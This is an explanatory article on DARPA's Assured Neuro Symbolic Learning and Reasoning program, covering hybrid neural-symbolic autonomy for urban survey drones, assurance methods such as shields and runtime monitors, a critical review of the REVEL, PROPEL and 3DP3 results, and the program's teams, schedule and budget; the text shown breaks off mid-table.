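# DARPA's Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning program and the assurance of hybrid AI for autonomy

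## What is the ANSR program, and what problem was it set up to solve?

Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) is a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative technology for the US Department of Defense. Since June 2022, the program has paid universities and companies to build autonomous systems that combine neural learning, which extracts patterns from data, with symbolic reasoning, which applies explicit rules and models, and to gather evidence that these systems will behave acceptably. The test case is a drone that surveys a dense urban area without human help. DARPA hypothesizes that these systems will hold up better in unfamiliar conditions than systems that use learning alone, and that engineers will find them easier to vouch for.

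### Basic concepts

A small drone might have to photograph every street in a few city blocks without entering the airspace over a hospital (a "keep-out zone" in the program's terms) or flying low over people.

Some component of the drone has to turn the camera's pixels into "person", "truck" or "wall". Nobody knows how to write rules about pixel values that do this, so engineers use neural learning. They run a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights, on many labelled pictures while an algorithm adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to the labels. The trained network usually works well on pictures that resemble the training set. If that set contained no one carrying an umbrella, the network may label a person under an umbrella, photographed from above, as "person" or as "parked car", and an engineer can't work out which by reading the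 weights.

Symbolic reasoning works on explicit statements. The drone might carry a map on which the hospital is a polygon, a rule that it must stay above 30 metres whenever a person is below, and a planning program that searches for routes consistent with both. An engineer can read the rule and change the 30 to a 40. But the rule takes effect only when another component detects a person below.

A drone that uses a network to label people and a planner to apply the rules to those labels is a neurosymbolic, or hybrid, system, in which trained networks and explicit symbols, rules, programs or logical models jointly produce the output. The usual alternative is an end-to-end network, a single trained network that maps sensor data to decisions or actions with no separately specified reasoning step. A drone built this way would go from camera image to steering command in one pass and would contain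 no 30-metre rule to inspect.

Before flying either version over a city, people will want assurance, which is justified confidence, based on evidence, that the system will behave acceptably in its intended use. Some of that evidence comes from test flights, and some comes from formal verification, a mathematical proof that a model of a system satisfies a stated specification. For the hospital rule, engineers would write the specification ("the drone's position is never inside the polygon"), model the planner's logic and the drone's motion in equations, and prove that no sequence of planned moves can violate it. The proof covers only the model, so if the wind is stronger than the equations allow for, the real drone can still end up over the hospital even though the proof is valid. Engineers combine proofs, test results and assumptions in an assurance case, a structured argument showing how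 they support a safety claim.

Runtime assurance means monitoring a system while it operates and switching to a trusted fallback when a safety condition is threatened. A small program might compare the drone's position with the hospital boundary many times a second and, if the drone gets too close, switch control to a simple routine that stops, climbs and flies home. This lets engineers leave the complicated part of the software unproven and concentrate on the monitor and the fallback, but the drone takes no photographs while it is flying home.

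### DARPA's diagnosis

In 2016 the Defense Science Board, a group that advises the Pentagon, stressed that military autonomy depends on trust. DARPA's call for proposals, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), said that high levels of autonomy "remain elusive", even though machine learning and the tools for checking it had improved enormously since 2016. DARPA attributed this to limits of learning from data itself, so in its view more checking of the same kind of network would not have solved the problem.

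The complaint that neural networks are brittle was already familiar. They generalize poorly to data unlike their training data, are hard to interpret, and can fail when the environment changes or someone deliberately alters the input. DARPA also cited theoretical work as evidence that the vulnerability to deliberate alterations is fundamental. This is awkward for DARPA's own proposal, because if no network can avoid this weakness, a hybrid drone that uses a network to process camera images still has it, and the symbolic part can at most catch or limit the consequences.

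DARPA is more specific about repair because it draws on experience from an earlier program, Assured Autonomy, which worked on vehicles and other physical machines whose software contains learned components. That program produced verification tools based on proof and on simulation, monitors that detect when a learned component departs from expected inputs or behaviour, recovery strategies, and a framework for writing assurance cases. These tools helped engineers find defects faster but did not give them a new way to fix them. A programmer can edit a bad rule, but a team whose network misses people under umbrellas has to collect umbrella pictures and train it again. DARPA objects that retraining is not guaranteed to remove the defect or make the network generalize better. Training shifts many weights at once to reduce the error over the whole data set, and no single weight contains the umbrella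 mistake, so the network can improve on umbrellas and get worse on bicycles. Test results from the old network also do not automatically apply to the new one, so part of the assurance work has to be redone.

DARPA accepted that runtime assurance keeps a vehicle safe, since the fallback protects people whatever the network does. Its objection was that a vehicle can't finish its mission if a brittle component keeps triggering the fallback. As a hypothetical example, suppose the survey covers 200 street segments, the fallback has an independent 1% chance of activating on each, and any activation ends the flight. The drone then completes the survey with probability 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%. A second drone with a 0.1% chance per segment completes it with a probability of about 82%. If the fallback always works, the two drones are equally safe, but the second is much more useful.

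DARPA arguably overrated runtime assurance here. A monitor for the hospital boundary needs little more than a position fix. A monitor for "a person is below" has to detect people, which is the task the network was failing at. How much a fallback improves safety therefore depends on whether the monitor can detect the dangerous condition more reliably than the component it guards.

Going back to hand-written software would not solve the problem either. Engineers had long built autonomous vehicles from condition-based rules, finite state machines (diagrams of modes and the events that move a system between them) and differential equations for physical motion. DARPA acknowledged that such software comes in modules that engineers can reuse and analyse, and that formal verification had already helped to harden safety-critical systems against cyberattack. But rules handle uncertainty and large volumes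 of raw sensor data poorly. They also do not cover events that programmers did not foresee, and common sense has proved impractical to write down. DARPA's example is Cyc, a decades-long project to encode everyday knowledge by hand, which had accumulated tens of millions of rules and was still inadequate for many real tasks. In the launch notice two days later, DARPA (2022) summarised the argument by saying that data-driven learning lacks transparency and robustness, while symbolic systems allow assurance but do not withstand real-world uncertainties.

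DARPA rejected the option of training much larger networks on much more data for two reasons. The first was that the growth of models was unsustainable because of the computing power and data it required. That forecast looks weak now, because industry kept building larger models and the Pentagon began buying from the companies that make them. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) reports that the Defense Department's AI office gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million for prototypes of frontier AI in June 2025, and that equivalent contracts for Anthropic, Google and xAI followed in July. The second reason was that military applications, such as a small drone flying over an unfamiliar city, have little training data and limited access to cloud-scale computing, must work in places nobody has seen before, and have to be open to audit. This reason does not depend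 on the forecast about the growth of models.

In the Forecast International article, analyst Vincent Carchidi treats ANSR's existence as evidence that purely neural systems are not certain to deliver an intelligent partner for soldiers, since DARPA would otherwise not need the program. This evidence is weak because DARPA explicitly asked for revolutionary rather than incremental ideas, and an agency that funds high-risk ideas will fund some that fail.

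DARPA has not changed its mind about the problem. In February 2026 another of its program managers, Benjamin Grosof, presented a separate program called CLARA. In the slides, *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, Grosof (2026) says that machine learning applies broadly but has weak assurance, weak explainability and frequent errors. He says that automated reasoning, his term for the symbolic side, has high assurance but applies narrowly and becomes too slow to compute when the logical language is rich. He adds that attaching specialized reasoning pieces to a system built around machine learning is not enough. CLARA is easily confused with ANSR, but it belongs to a different DARPA office and aims at large assemblies of AI components for uses such as logistics, wargaming and medical guidance. DARPA was starting this second program from the same trade-off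 more than three years after opening ANSR, which suggests that it did not consider the matter settled.

DARPA attributed several faults in learned components to their lack of background knowledge about the world, so for ANSR it proposed adding symbols to them.

### What DARPA means by "trustworthy"

DARPA separates trust from trustworthiness. Trust, informally, is a person's confidence that an autonomous system can perform an underspecified task. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, and DARPA calls a system trustworthy if it meets three conditions:

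1. It is robust to "domain-informed and adversarial perturbations".
2. An assurance framework supports it, one that creates and analyses varied kinds of evidence for judging safety and risk.
3. It is predictable "with respect to some specification and models of fitness".

The program's official web page, DARPA's *ANSR*, carries the same three conditions.

Adversarial perturbations, in the first condition, are changes someone makes deliberately to cause a failure, such as a printed pattern that stops a network from recognizing a truck. DARPA did not define domain-informed perturbations. The best hint is in its evaluation plans, which call for changes in how people and vehicles move in a scene or in which types of them appear. A drone trained on streets full of cars would face such a change on a street full of motorcycles, with no enemy involved.

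The second condition calls for varied evidence, which could include a proof about the planner, a few thousand simulated flights and the log of a runtime monitor. These results can't be measured on a common scale, so someone has to combine them into one argument and state how much risk remains. In the CLARA program, Grosof defines assurance more narrowly, as verifiability with strong explainability. ANSR's definition allows evidence that falls short of proof, including measurements of risk in situations that no proof covers.

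The third condition makes predictability relative to "some specification" but leaves open which one. A drone can meet its specification perfectly and still fly into a power line if the engineers forgot to mention power lines. The condition is also in tension with DARPA's account of trust, which concerns tasks that nobody has fully specified. DARPA was aware of at least part of the difficulty and told proposers to expect specifications that change with the needs of the mission.

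The three conditions do not include mission performance, unless "models of fitness" is meant to cover it. DARPA planned to measure that separately. The distinction matters for reading any result from the program, because better mission performance, better robustness and stronger evidence of safety are different achievements, and showing one does not establish the others. A hybrid drone could find more vehicles than its rivals and still be easy to fool. It could also survive every attack in testing without anyone having proved anything about it.

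DARPA also conceded that trustworthiness is hard to quantify, and made measuring it a research topic within the program. It proposed to assess whether a system still performs acceptably when events depart from the planned scenario, and how transparent and predictable assurance arguments and evidence make its behaviour.

### Who does what

DARPA divided the work into four technical areas and announced in September 2023 which organizations would work on each (*ANSRs to Hard AI Questions*, 2023).

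| Technical area | Task | Organizations |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Algorithms and architectures | Build AI that integrates neural learning with symbolic reasoning | Collins Aerospace; SRI International; Carnegie Mellon, Monash and Vanderbilt universities; University of Central Florida; University of California (Berkeley and Los Angeles campuses) |
| 2. Specification and assurance | Produce evidence of correctness and quantify the risk that remains | SRI International; Vanderbilt University; University of California, Berkeley; Collins Aerospace |
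| 3. Platforms and capability demonstration | Supply the vehicle, the simulation and the mission problems | Systems & Technology Research (STR) |
| 4. Assurance assays and evaluation | Attack the systems and test the claims made for them | Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory |

DARPA wanted the algorithm teams to develop hybrid methods for perception, planning and control, and larger architectures that combine many such methods, with some means of monitoring each part. It gave three research problems as examples: extracting symbolic knowledge from inside a trained network, using knowledge of the context to adjust the network, and reasoning back and forth between neural and symbolic representations.

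The assurance teams have to translate these hybrids into a form that proof tools can handle, then work out the assured region, the set of conditions in which engineers have shown that the system meets its specification. DARPA calls the conditions outside it regions of no assurance, and there the teams must estimate the risk and try to reduce it. DARPA asked for an assured region as large as possible relative to the conditions the mission is likely to involve. It also asked the teams to study the trade-off between the size of that region and the strictness of the specification. Suppose engineers can prove that the drone stays at least five metres from buildings in winds up to 20 kilometres an hour. If they require only two metres, the proof may hold in winds up to 40. The assured region is then larger only because the specification is weaker, and the drone is no better. Comparing two systems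 by the size of their assured regions is therefore fair only if their specifications match.

STR provides a vehicle with ordinary navigation software already on board, a simulated copy of it for early experiments, and the problems, data sets and background knowledge that the algorithm teams need. The Applied Physics Laboratory acts as a red team, trying to break what the other teams have built. It develops attacks suited to hybrid systems, tests the assurance claims as well as the algorithms, and chooses the baselines for judging the results.

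All four organizations working on assurance also work on algorithms. This overlap was likely because DARPA accepted joint proposals for those two areas and for no other combination. The benefit is that a team that must later prove something about its design has a reason to choose one that makes proof possible. However, the assurance evidence then comes from organizations with a stake in the algorithms, even if different people within them do the two jobs. The laboratory's evaluation is therefore the main independent check in the program's structure, and its findings should carry more weight than a team's report on its own system.

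### Schedule, budget and management

DARPA planned three phases, each ending in demonstrations. Phase 1 (18 months) was for developing prototype algorithms and trying out separate pieces of the mission in simulation. In Phase 2 (15 months), the teams were to join the pieces into a complete system and assure the whole mission. Phase 3 (15 months) was for holding a live exercise at a military site and passing the technology on to users.

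DARPA told proposers to budget for a start date of January 5, 2023. Counting from that date, Phase 1 would end in early July 2024, Phase 2 in early October 2025 and Phase 3 in early January 2027. These are only planning dates. DARPA did not announce the teams until September 25, 2023, more than eight months into the nominal first phase.

The program is small by Pentagon standards. Forecast International, using the Defense Department's June 2025 budget estimates, lists $9.6 million for fiscal year 2023, $14 million for 2024, $19 million for 2025 and $4 million for 2026. The four years total about $47 million, less than a quarter of the ceiling on the OpenAI contract alone. SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* gives the institute's share as 5.4 million. Forecast International attributes the drop in 2026 to a reshuffling of budget lines and, "likely", to the program's approaching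 end. But the program's planned schedule puts fiscal year 2026 almost entirely within Phase 3, the live-flight phase. Four million dollars seems little for live flights, unless money from earlier years or another budget line paid for part of them.

ANSR changed managers before its nominal start date. Sandeep Neema was managing the program when DARPA invited proposals in June 2022. Alvaro Velasquez, who had run machine-intelligence research for the Air Force Research Laboratory's Information Directorate, joined DARPA that August. He had taken over ANSR by November 17, the date of DARPA's podcast episode *The model (and simulation) researcher* (2022), and he spoke for the program when DARPA announced the teams.

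He still appears to manage ANSR. His DARPA staff biography lists it among his programs, along with Assured Autonomy. His University of Colorado Boulder biography, *Alvaro Velasquez*, describes him as an assistant professor and a current DARPA program manager who leads work on neurosymbolic AI and autonomy, but it does not name ANSR. Neither biography is dated, so the manager may have changed recently.

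DARPA launched ANSR from its Information Innovation Office (I2O), which now appears as the Information Processing Techniques Office in DARPA's *About the Information Processing Techniques Office*. J.C.R. Licklider, who wrote a well-known essay on "man-computer symbiosis" in 1960, once headed an earlier DARPA office of the same name.

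## Why might combining learning with symbolic reasoning make autonomy easier to assure?

DARPA attributed several faults of learned components to a lack of background knowledge and to training that treats observations as unrelated, although they often share an underlying cause. A network that labels video frames one at a time can output "truck", "shed", "truck" for the same parked vehicle, because it does not represent the fact that a truck remains a truck from one frame to the next. DARPA expected hybrid algorithms with symbolic knowledge to "deliver robust inference, generalize to new situations, and provide evidence for assurance and trust".

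### Three claims in one hypothesis

That expectation bundles three claims that need different evidence:

1. Background knowledge improves generalization, meaning performance in conditions unlike the training data.
2. Symbolic constraints improve robustness, meaning that the system keeps working when something disturbs its inputs.
3. People and proof tools can analyse explicit representations, which they mostly can't do with a network's weights.

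Any one of these claims could be true even if the other two are false. Suppose engineers use street maps and a physics simulator to generate training pictures of fifty cities, then train an end-to-end network on them. The network may well fly better over a fifty-first city. But the background knowledge is now stored only in the network's weights, so there is no rule to check, and a printed pattern on a truck's roof may still fool the network.

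A hybrid method might improve only robustness. Suppose engineers train a network with a penalty for reporting that a vehicle jumped 100 metres between frames. The network may then cope better with a flickering camera but be no better at recognizing vehicles in a new city. It also contains no speed limit that an engineer could inspect, because the penalty only adjusted the weights.

Ease of analysis is the easiest property to achieve, but it does not make a controller safe. If a controller always flies north at five metres per second, an engineer can prove exactly when it will collide with a building in its path.

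Researchers often claim these benefits together. Acharya, Raza and colleagues (2023), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, credit the interaction of neural and symbolic parts with better generalization, robustness and interpretability. Velasquez, who was managing ANSR by then, is a co-author. Interpretability bears most directly on assurance, and evidence of better generalization or robustness doesn't show that a system is more interpretable.

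### The training loop DARPA sketched

DARPA illustrated its idea with a training procedure, using a picture of a hill that it called "grossly oversimplified". Each point on the hill is one setting of a network's weights, and the height is how well the network fits the data. Ordinary training climbs to the top of the hill, where the network fits the data well but does not represent the process that produced them.

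The modified procedure adds a second space, made up of everything one can build from "domain primitives" such as equations or pieces of program. Training then alternates between the two:

1. A gradient update (a small adjustment of all the weights in the direction that improves the fit) moves the network up the hill.
2. A search looks for a composition of primitives that reproduces the data.
3. The procedure combines this composition with the network and scores the pair.
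4. The steps repeat until the composition stops changing, which is called a fixed point.

For example, a drone might have to predict where pedestrians will walk, using primitives such as "follow the pavement", "stop at the kerb" and "cross at a crossing". The network learns rough predictions from recorded tracks, and the search finds that the program "follow the pavement, then cross at the nearest crossing" reproduces most of those predictions. The network can then learn mainly from what the program gets wrong, such as people swerving around puddles. DARPA imagined that the finished system would similarly alternate between its neural and symbolic parts until it reached an answer that agreed with both.

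DARPA described this approach as only notional and expected many different architectures, but several of the gaps matter for assurance. Someone has to choose the primitives, and if none of them means "run across the road", no combination of them will reproduce a jaywalker. The sketch also does not specify how closely the program must match the data. A strict match would force the program to reproduce sensor noise. With a loose match, many programs would fit, including some that attach the wrong meanings to their symbols (a reasoning shortcut).

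The most awkward gap is that a proof about the program does not carry over to the combined system if the network can overrule the program when the two disagree.

DARPA also gave no reason to expect the loop to converge. It could alternate forever between two programs, each suited to the network the other produces. If the search only tries small edits, the loop could also settle on a mediocre program that no small edit improves.

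*Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) provides the closest theory. DARPA named its main ingredients, "imitation learning and mirror descent", among the methods that proposers might use. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that keeps its accumulated penalty low. The paper's method, PROPEL, improves a policy by gradient steps on a neural component, then "projects" the result by searching for a short program that imitates it.

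Verma and colleagues proved that after T rounds, the programs' average cost exceeds that of the best possible program by an amount of order

σ√(1/T + ε) + β

where σ measures the noise in the gradient estimates, ε the error of the program search and β the bias of the gradient. More rounds shrink 1/T but leave ε and β untouched. The bound also concerns an average, so the programs can keep changing forever without violating it.

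The proof assumes the cost function is convex, which implies that averaging two policies never gives a cost above the average of their costs. Driving can easily break this assumption. If one policy swerves left around an obstacle and another swerves right, both avoid it, but their average drives straight into it.

### Verified exploration

DARPA cited two recent results as grounds for confidence. The first was *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020). A system that learns by trial and error has to try actions before anyone knows whether they are good, and on a real robot some of those actions cause damage. The researchers wanted every policy to be provably safe, including those used during training.

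Earlier methods used a shield, a trusted policy that takes over whenever the learner is about to do something forbidden. Engineers built the shield before training and did not update it afterwards, so it could keep blocking useful actions. Verifying the learner's neural network after each update was too slow. Anderson and colleagues report that the best tools of the time could not verify any network from their test problems within half an hour. Their method, REVEL, therefore avoids verifying the network.

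REVEL uses a neural policy f, which proposes an action in each state s, and a symbolic policy g, which serves as the shield and is simple enough for a proof tool. It also needs a worst-case model of the environment, P#, which gives every state that could follow a given action. The last ingredient is a set of states φ, called an inductive invariant. It must include all the starting states and no unsafe ones, and the shield must never leave it under any outcome that P# allows. The combined policy h is

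h(s) = f(s) if P#(s, f(s)) ⊆ φ, and g(s) otherwise.

In words, h takes the network's action if every state it could lead to lies in φ, and takes the shield's action if not.

In a made-up example, a drone is flying towards a keep-out zone, and s is its distance from the boundary. Each second it moves by the commanded amount, and wind shifts it by up to 1 metre either way. The shield retreats at 1 metre per second, so even the worst gust can't bring the drone closer, and φ can be "at least 2 metres away". At 10 metres, the network proposes to advance by 5. That would leave the drone 4 to 6 metres from the boundary, so the drone advances. At 6 metres, the same proposal could leave it 0 to 2 metres away, so the shield takes over and the drone backs off.

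The drone starts in φ, which contains no unsafe state. If the network's action passes the check, the next state is also in φ, because that is what the check tests. If the action fails, the shield acts instead and keeps the drone in φ. The drone therefore never reaches an unsafe state. This safety proof doesn't depend on what the network f computes, so it holds even if f is enormous or badly trained.

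Training repeats three steps:

- **Lift.** REVEL trains a network to imitate the current shield g, then forms the combined policy from g, φ and that network.
- **Update.** Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the network to reduce the cost. The shield and φ stay the same, so the proof still applies.
- **Project.** REVEL searches for a new shield that imitates the improved policy as closely as possible and still has a safety proof, along with a new φ.

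Projection is the hard step. Each shield divides the state space into regions with flat boundaries and uses one linear formula in each region. To refine a shield, REVEL splits a region in two and fits a new formula to each half in small steps. Before each step, it draws a box around the current formula's parameters and trims the box until a proof tool can show that every formula inside is safe. The step must end inside the box.

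The proof tool uses abstract interpretation, which follows a set of states through the policy and the environment at once. This set includes every state the system can reach, and may include some it never reaches. As long as P# is right, the tool therefore cannot accept an unsafe shield, though it may reject a safe one.

REVEL is fairly close to DARPA's sketch. It has a gradient update, a search for a symbolic representation and a step that recombines the two. But its search imitates a policy's behaviour instead of reproducing a data set, and it doesn't repeat the steps until the result stops changing. In the experiments, it built five new shields at even intervals during training and then stopped.

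Anderson and colleagues also extend the PROPEL bound by a term proportional to ζ, an upper limit on how often the shield intervenes. While the shield is acting, the network's proposal has no effect, so the learner gets no useful information about it. The extended bound still assumes a convex cost, but the safety proof does not.

The safety proof does need an accurate P#. Anderson and colleagues wrote one by hand for each of their ten test problems, working from the physics and replacing curves such as sine waves with straight-line upper and lower bounds. If such a model is too optimistic, the guarantee fails. In the drone example, suppose the network proposes to advance 5 metres when the drone is 8 metres from the boundary. The check predicts that the drone will end up 2 to 4 metres from the boundary and allows the move. If a gust then pushes the drone 4 metres further forward, it ends up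 1 metre inside the zone.

The guarantee in the experiments also covers only a fixed number of time steps and assumes the state s is known exactly. The paper lists the fixed environment model as a limitation and warns that users who specify the environment or the safety property badly may feel safer than they are.

The ten problems were simulations, such as driving to a target under a speed limit, steering around an obstacle, and following another car without hitting it. The comparison methods were DDPG, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, with an added penalty for safety violations; CPO, an algorithm designed to respect safety constraints while learning; and a version of REVEL that never updated its shield.

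DDPG and CPO each broke the safety rule on eight of the ten problems. On one problem, swinging up a pendulum without exceeding a speed limit, CPO averaged 9,906 violations per run. The REVEL paper reports no violation counts for REVEL itself and relies on the proof instead.

Enforcing safety did not reduce performance much. REVEL matched or beat DDPG on seven problems, and it beat the fixed shield on four, two of them by a wide margin. On eight of the problems, however, REVEL spent an average of 87% of its training time building shields. In the most extreme case, building shields took about seven hours, while updating the network took 16 minutes.

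So REVEL is good evidence that explicit representations can make a proof feasible, at least for small simulated control problems with a trusted model of the environment.

### Does DARPA's description fit?

DARPA described this work as learning symbolic policies "in the form of a small program that is interpretable and verifiable". It said the approach performs well in a known environment and "generalizes well by remaining safe (crash-free) in an unknown environment".

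The first part fits only loosely. REVEL learns verifiable shields, but its final policy still includes the network, and nobody tested whether a person could understand the shields. The second part doesn't fit, because REVEL can't start without P#, and Anderson and colleagues had already written P# for every environment they tested.

DARPA's words fit an earlier paper much better. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) produced programs that drive in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. Their method first trains a neural driver and then searches for a short program that imitates it. The search is limited to programs that switch between PID controllers, which are standard controllers that correct for the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. One resulting program for the accelerator reads two of the 29 sensors.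 It sets the target engine speed to 0.44 (on a scale from 0 to 1) when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, and to 0.40 otherwise.

Verma and colleagues ran a separate test for each of the three claims:

| Claim | Test | Program | Neural driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | Four unseen tracks | Finished all four | Crashed on all four, after 1.6 to 3.2 km |
| Robustness | Two key sensors subject to blocking with 50% probability, on the easier training track | Drove 1,976 m before crashing | Drove 21 m before crashing |
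| Analysis | Automatic proof | Proofs of smoothness and of limits on commands | Judged too large for the verifiers of the time |

The programs were slower than the neural driver on the tracks they had trained on. On the harder track, a lap took them 2 minutes 39 seconds, compared with 1 minute 50 seconds for the neural driver.

The proofs do not cover crashing, so the "crash-free" claim is based only on test drives over four tracks. One proof shows that if the engine speed has barely changed over the last six readings, the accelerator command can't jump by 0.49 or more. Another limits the size of the commands, but according to the paper this is not very useful in TORCS because the simulator clips extreme commands anyway. DARPA's description seems to combine these test drives with REVEL's proofs, but neither system had both.

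Even the test drives look less impressive in a larger follow-up, in which Verma and colleagues tested PROPEL on twenty pairings of a training track with an unseen track, with 25 runs for each. The programs crashed in more than half of the runs on ten of the pairings, compared with eighteen for the neural driver. The programs transferred better, but Verma and colleagues wrote that generalization left much room for improvement.

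There is also a good chance that the program form had little to do with it. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs survived unseen corners because they drove more slowly. The neural driver's reward at each moment was

β·V·cos θ − |V·sin θ| − V·|d|

where V is the speed, θ the angle between the car and the track, and d the distance from the centre line. The first term rewards speed along the track. The original experiments used β = 1, and Rajabpour and colleagues retrained the networks with β = 0.5, which halves that reward.

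The cautious networks often finished the tracks that the original networks had failed to finish. Of the 13 networks that learned the first training track, 76% finished one unseen track and 69% finished the other. All four networks that learned the second training track finished both of its unseen tracks. Training was unreliable, though, and succeeded in only 13 of 30 attempts on the first training track and 4 of 15 on the second.

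A restrictive programming language may itself make a driver cautious, but if halving one number in the reward has much the same effect, these races are weak evidence that symbols improve generalization. Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to have an advantage on tasks that are hard to represent with a network, such as those that need a stack (a memory that returns the most recently stored item first).

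Ease of analysis also distinguishes hybrid systems less than it once did, because engineers can now verify some neural policies directly. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) covers tools that take a trained policy and a safety property and return a counterexample, a guarantee about the states the system can reach, or a list of unsafe regions. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) presents a way to fine-tune an image-based controller until it is provably safe, using an image generator in place of the real camera. Symbolic reasoning may still make a safety proof easier, but a proof doesn't always require it.

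### Correcting a network's view of a scene

DARPA's second example, *3DP3* (Gothoskar, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2021), concerns perception. An earlier DARPA program, Machine Common Sense, helped fund the work. 3DP3 estimates the poses (positions and orientations) of household objects from a colour picture with a depth value for each pixel. A neural network called DenseFusion supplies a first guess for each object, and 3DP3 tries to improve it.

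3DP3 relies on a probabilistic program, which is a program that makes random choices. This one describes how a tabletop scene comes about. It picks some objects, decides which of them rest flat on which others, places them accordingly, and renders the depth image that a camera would record. This structure of objects and contacts is called a scene graph. Run forwards, the program invents scenes. 3DP3 works backwards from a recorded image to the scenes that could have produced it, using Bayes' rule:

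P(scene | image) ∝ P(image | scene) × P(scene)

The first factor on the right compares the rendered depth image with the recorded one. The second is the background knowledge, including the rule that objects often lie flat on each other.

If DenseFusion estimates that a clamp is tilted and 3 centimetres above the box it actually lies on, the rendered points for the clamp won't match the recorded ones, so this scene has a low probability. 3DP3 proposes random changes to a pose or to the scene graph (for example, "the clamp rests on the box") and accepts or rejects each one by a rule that favours more probable scenes. Once the scene graph has the clamp resting on the box, the box's depth readings help determine the clamp's height and tilt. If an object is leaning on something instead of lying flat, 3DP3 can remove the contact from the scene graph.

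DARPA reported that this method was "30-40% above baseline" in accuracy in several cases, without saying what the percentages measure. Gothoskar and colleagues define accuracy as the share of test images in which the pose error is below a threshold. The error is the average distance from points on the object in its estimated pose to the nearest points on the object in its true pose. With a 1-centimetre threshold on real images, DenseFusion scored 56% for the bowl and 33% for the large clamp, while 3DP3 scored 96% and 71%. DARPA probably meant percentage-point gaps like these, which are 40 and 38 points, since the clamp's score more than doubled in relative terms.

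The two methods were within 3 percentage points of each other for 16 of the 21 objects at the 1-centimetre threshold, so the large gains were exceptions. At 2 centimetres, the gap shrank to 2 points for the bowl and disappeared for the clamp, so many of the errors that 3DP3 corrected were between 1 and 2 centimetres.

It is also unclear how much of the gain should be attributed to symbolic reasoning. Gothoskar and colleagues tested a version without contact relationships, which still scored 96% for the bowl and 70% for the large clamp. Nearly all the improvement on those two objects therefore came from fitting a 3D shape to the depth image. Reasoning about what rests on what added one percentage point for the clamp and none for the bowl. It helped more with a mustard bottle partly hidden behind another object, raising the score from 43% to 70% at a threshold of half a centimetre.

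That bottle comes from a second test on 2,000 synthetic images, with unusual viewpoints, stacked objects and objects that were partly hidden or partly out of view. 3DP3 was usually more accurate than DenseFusion, sometimes by a lot. For a single soup can on a table, it scored 100% at 1 centimetre and DenseFusion scored 36%. DenseFusion did better on some partly hidden objects, including the same mustard bottle at 1 centimetre (95% against 84%). 3DP3 did not start from DenseFusion's estimates in this test, so the results don't measure how well it can correct DenseFusion's errors.

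3DP3 ran about 20 times slower than DenseFusion, which would matter on a moving drone. Its model also allows solid objects to overlap and does not account for whether a stack would fall over. In these tests it received the number and types of objects in advance, whereas a drone over a city has to infer them.

3DP3 supports the claim about generalization and, if hidden objects count as a disturbance, part of the claim about robustness. It gives little support to the claim about analysis, because an engineer can read "the clamp rests on the box" in the output, but nobody has proved how often such statements are true.

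### What the two results justified in 2022

The two papers were good reasons to fund research. One showed that a learner can improve while a proof holds at every step, and the other showed that a model of the physical scene can correct a network's mistakes. But they gave little reason to expect one system to deliver all three benefits, because no system in either paper had done so. Neither paper tested inputs deliberately altered to cause a failure, although DARPA's definition of trustworthiness included robustness to such attacks.

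The bigger problem is that an ANSR drone needs both abilities in sequence. It has to locate things from camera images, then choose moves that are provably safe given that information. REVEL's check assumes that the first step is perfect. Suppose the drone from the earlier example is 5 metres from the keep-out zone, but its perception system reports 8. The check approves an advance of 5 metres because it predicts that the drone will end up 2 to 4 metres from the zone. The drone could instead end up 1 metre inside it, even if the wind stays within the model's limits and the proof contains no mistake.

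To rule this out, engineers would need a trustworthy upper limit on the perception error, and the shield would have to allow for errors up to that limit. 3DP3 can't supply that limit. It reduced errors on average, but for the large clamp it was still off by more than 1 centimetre in 29% of the real images.

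## How do the hybrid designs combine neural networks and symbols?

REVEL used symbols to check the action that a network proposed, and 3DP3 used them to correct a network's estimate of a scene. Engineers can also use symbols at several other points, and where they use them largely determines what they can guarantee. A rule used only in training may not constrain the drone in flight, while a rule that filters actions in flight applies to every action but depends on the accuracy of the facts it receives.

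Acharya and colleagues describe two established ways of sorting hybrid designs. The computer scientist Henry Kautz proposed six types, which range from a network with symbols only at its input and output to a network with a reasoner embedded inside it. A later scheme has three classes: networks that narrow a reasoner's search, reasoners that supply a network with knowledge, and systems that alternate between the two. For assurance, it is more useful to sort by where the symbols enter:

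| Where the symbols enter | Input | Intermediate symbols | Learned | Fixed by hand | What the design enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Labelled data and a logical constraint | The network's yes-or-no outputs | Network weights | The constraint | Nothing after training, though violations become rarer |
| Differentiable logic program | Sensor data | Facts with probabilities | Network weights | The rules | The answer follows from the facts by the rules |
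| Code written by a language model | A request in ordinary language | The program and the values it computes | The language model, in advance | The functions the program may call | The computer runs the program as written |
| Task automaton | Observations and a task | Events such as "reached the depot" | The policy and the encoding of the task | The task and the way to detect events | An exact record of progress, if the events are right |
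| Logical decision-maker above perception | Detections and a goal | Facts about the scene | Perception networks | The rules | No action that the rules forbid, if the facts are right |

Many systems mix these designs. In a neurosymbolic behavior tree, for example, engineers put neural networks inside a hand-written tree of conditions and actions.

### Constraints in the training loss

Training adjusts a neural network to reduce its loss, a number that usually measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) introduced an extra term, the semantic loss, which grows as the outputs become more likely to break a logical rule.

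Suppose an operator is looking for one particular red truck. A network gives a probability of 0.8 that the truck is at the north crossing and 0.6 that it is at the south crossing at the same moment. These can't both be true. If we treat the two outputs as independent, the four combinations have these probabilities:

| North | South | Probability | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
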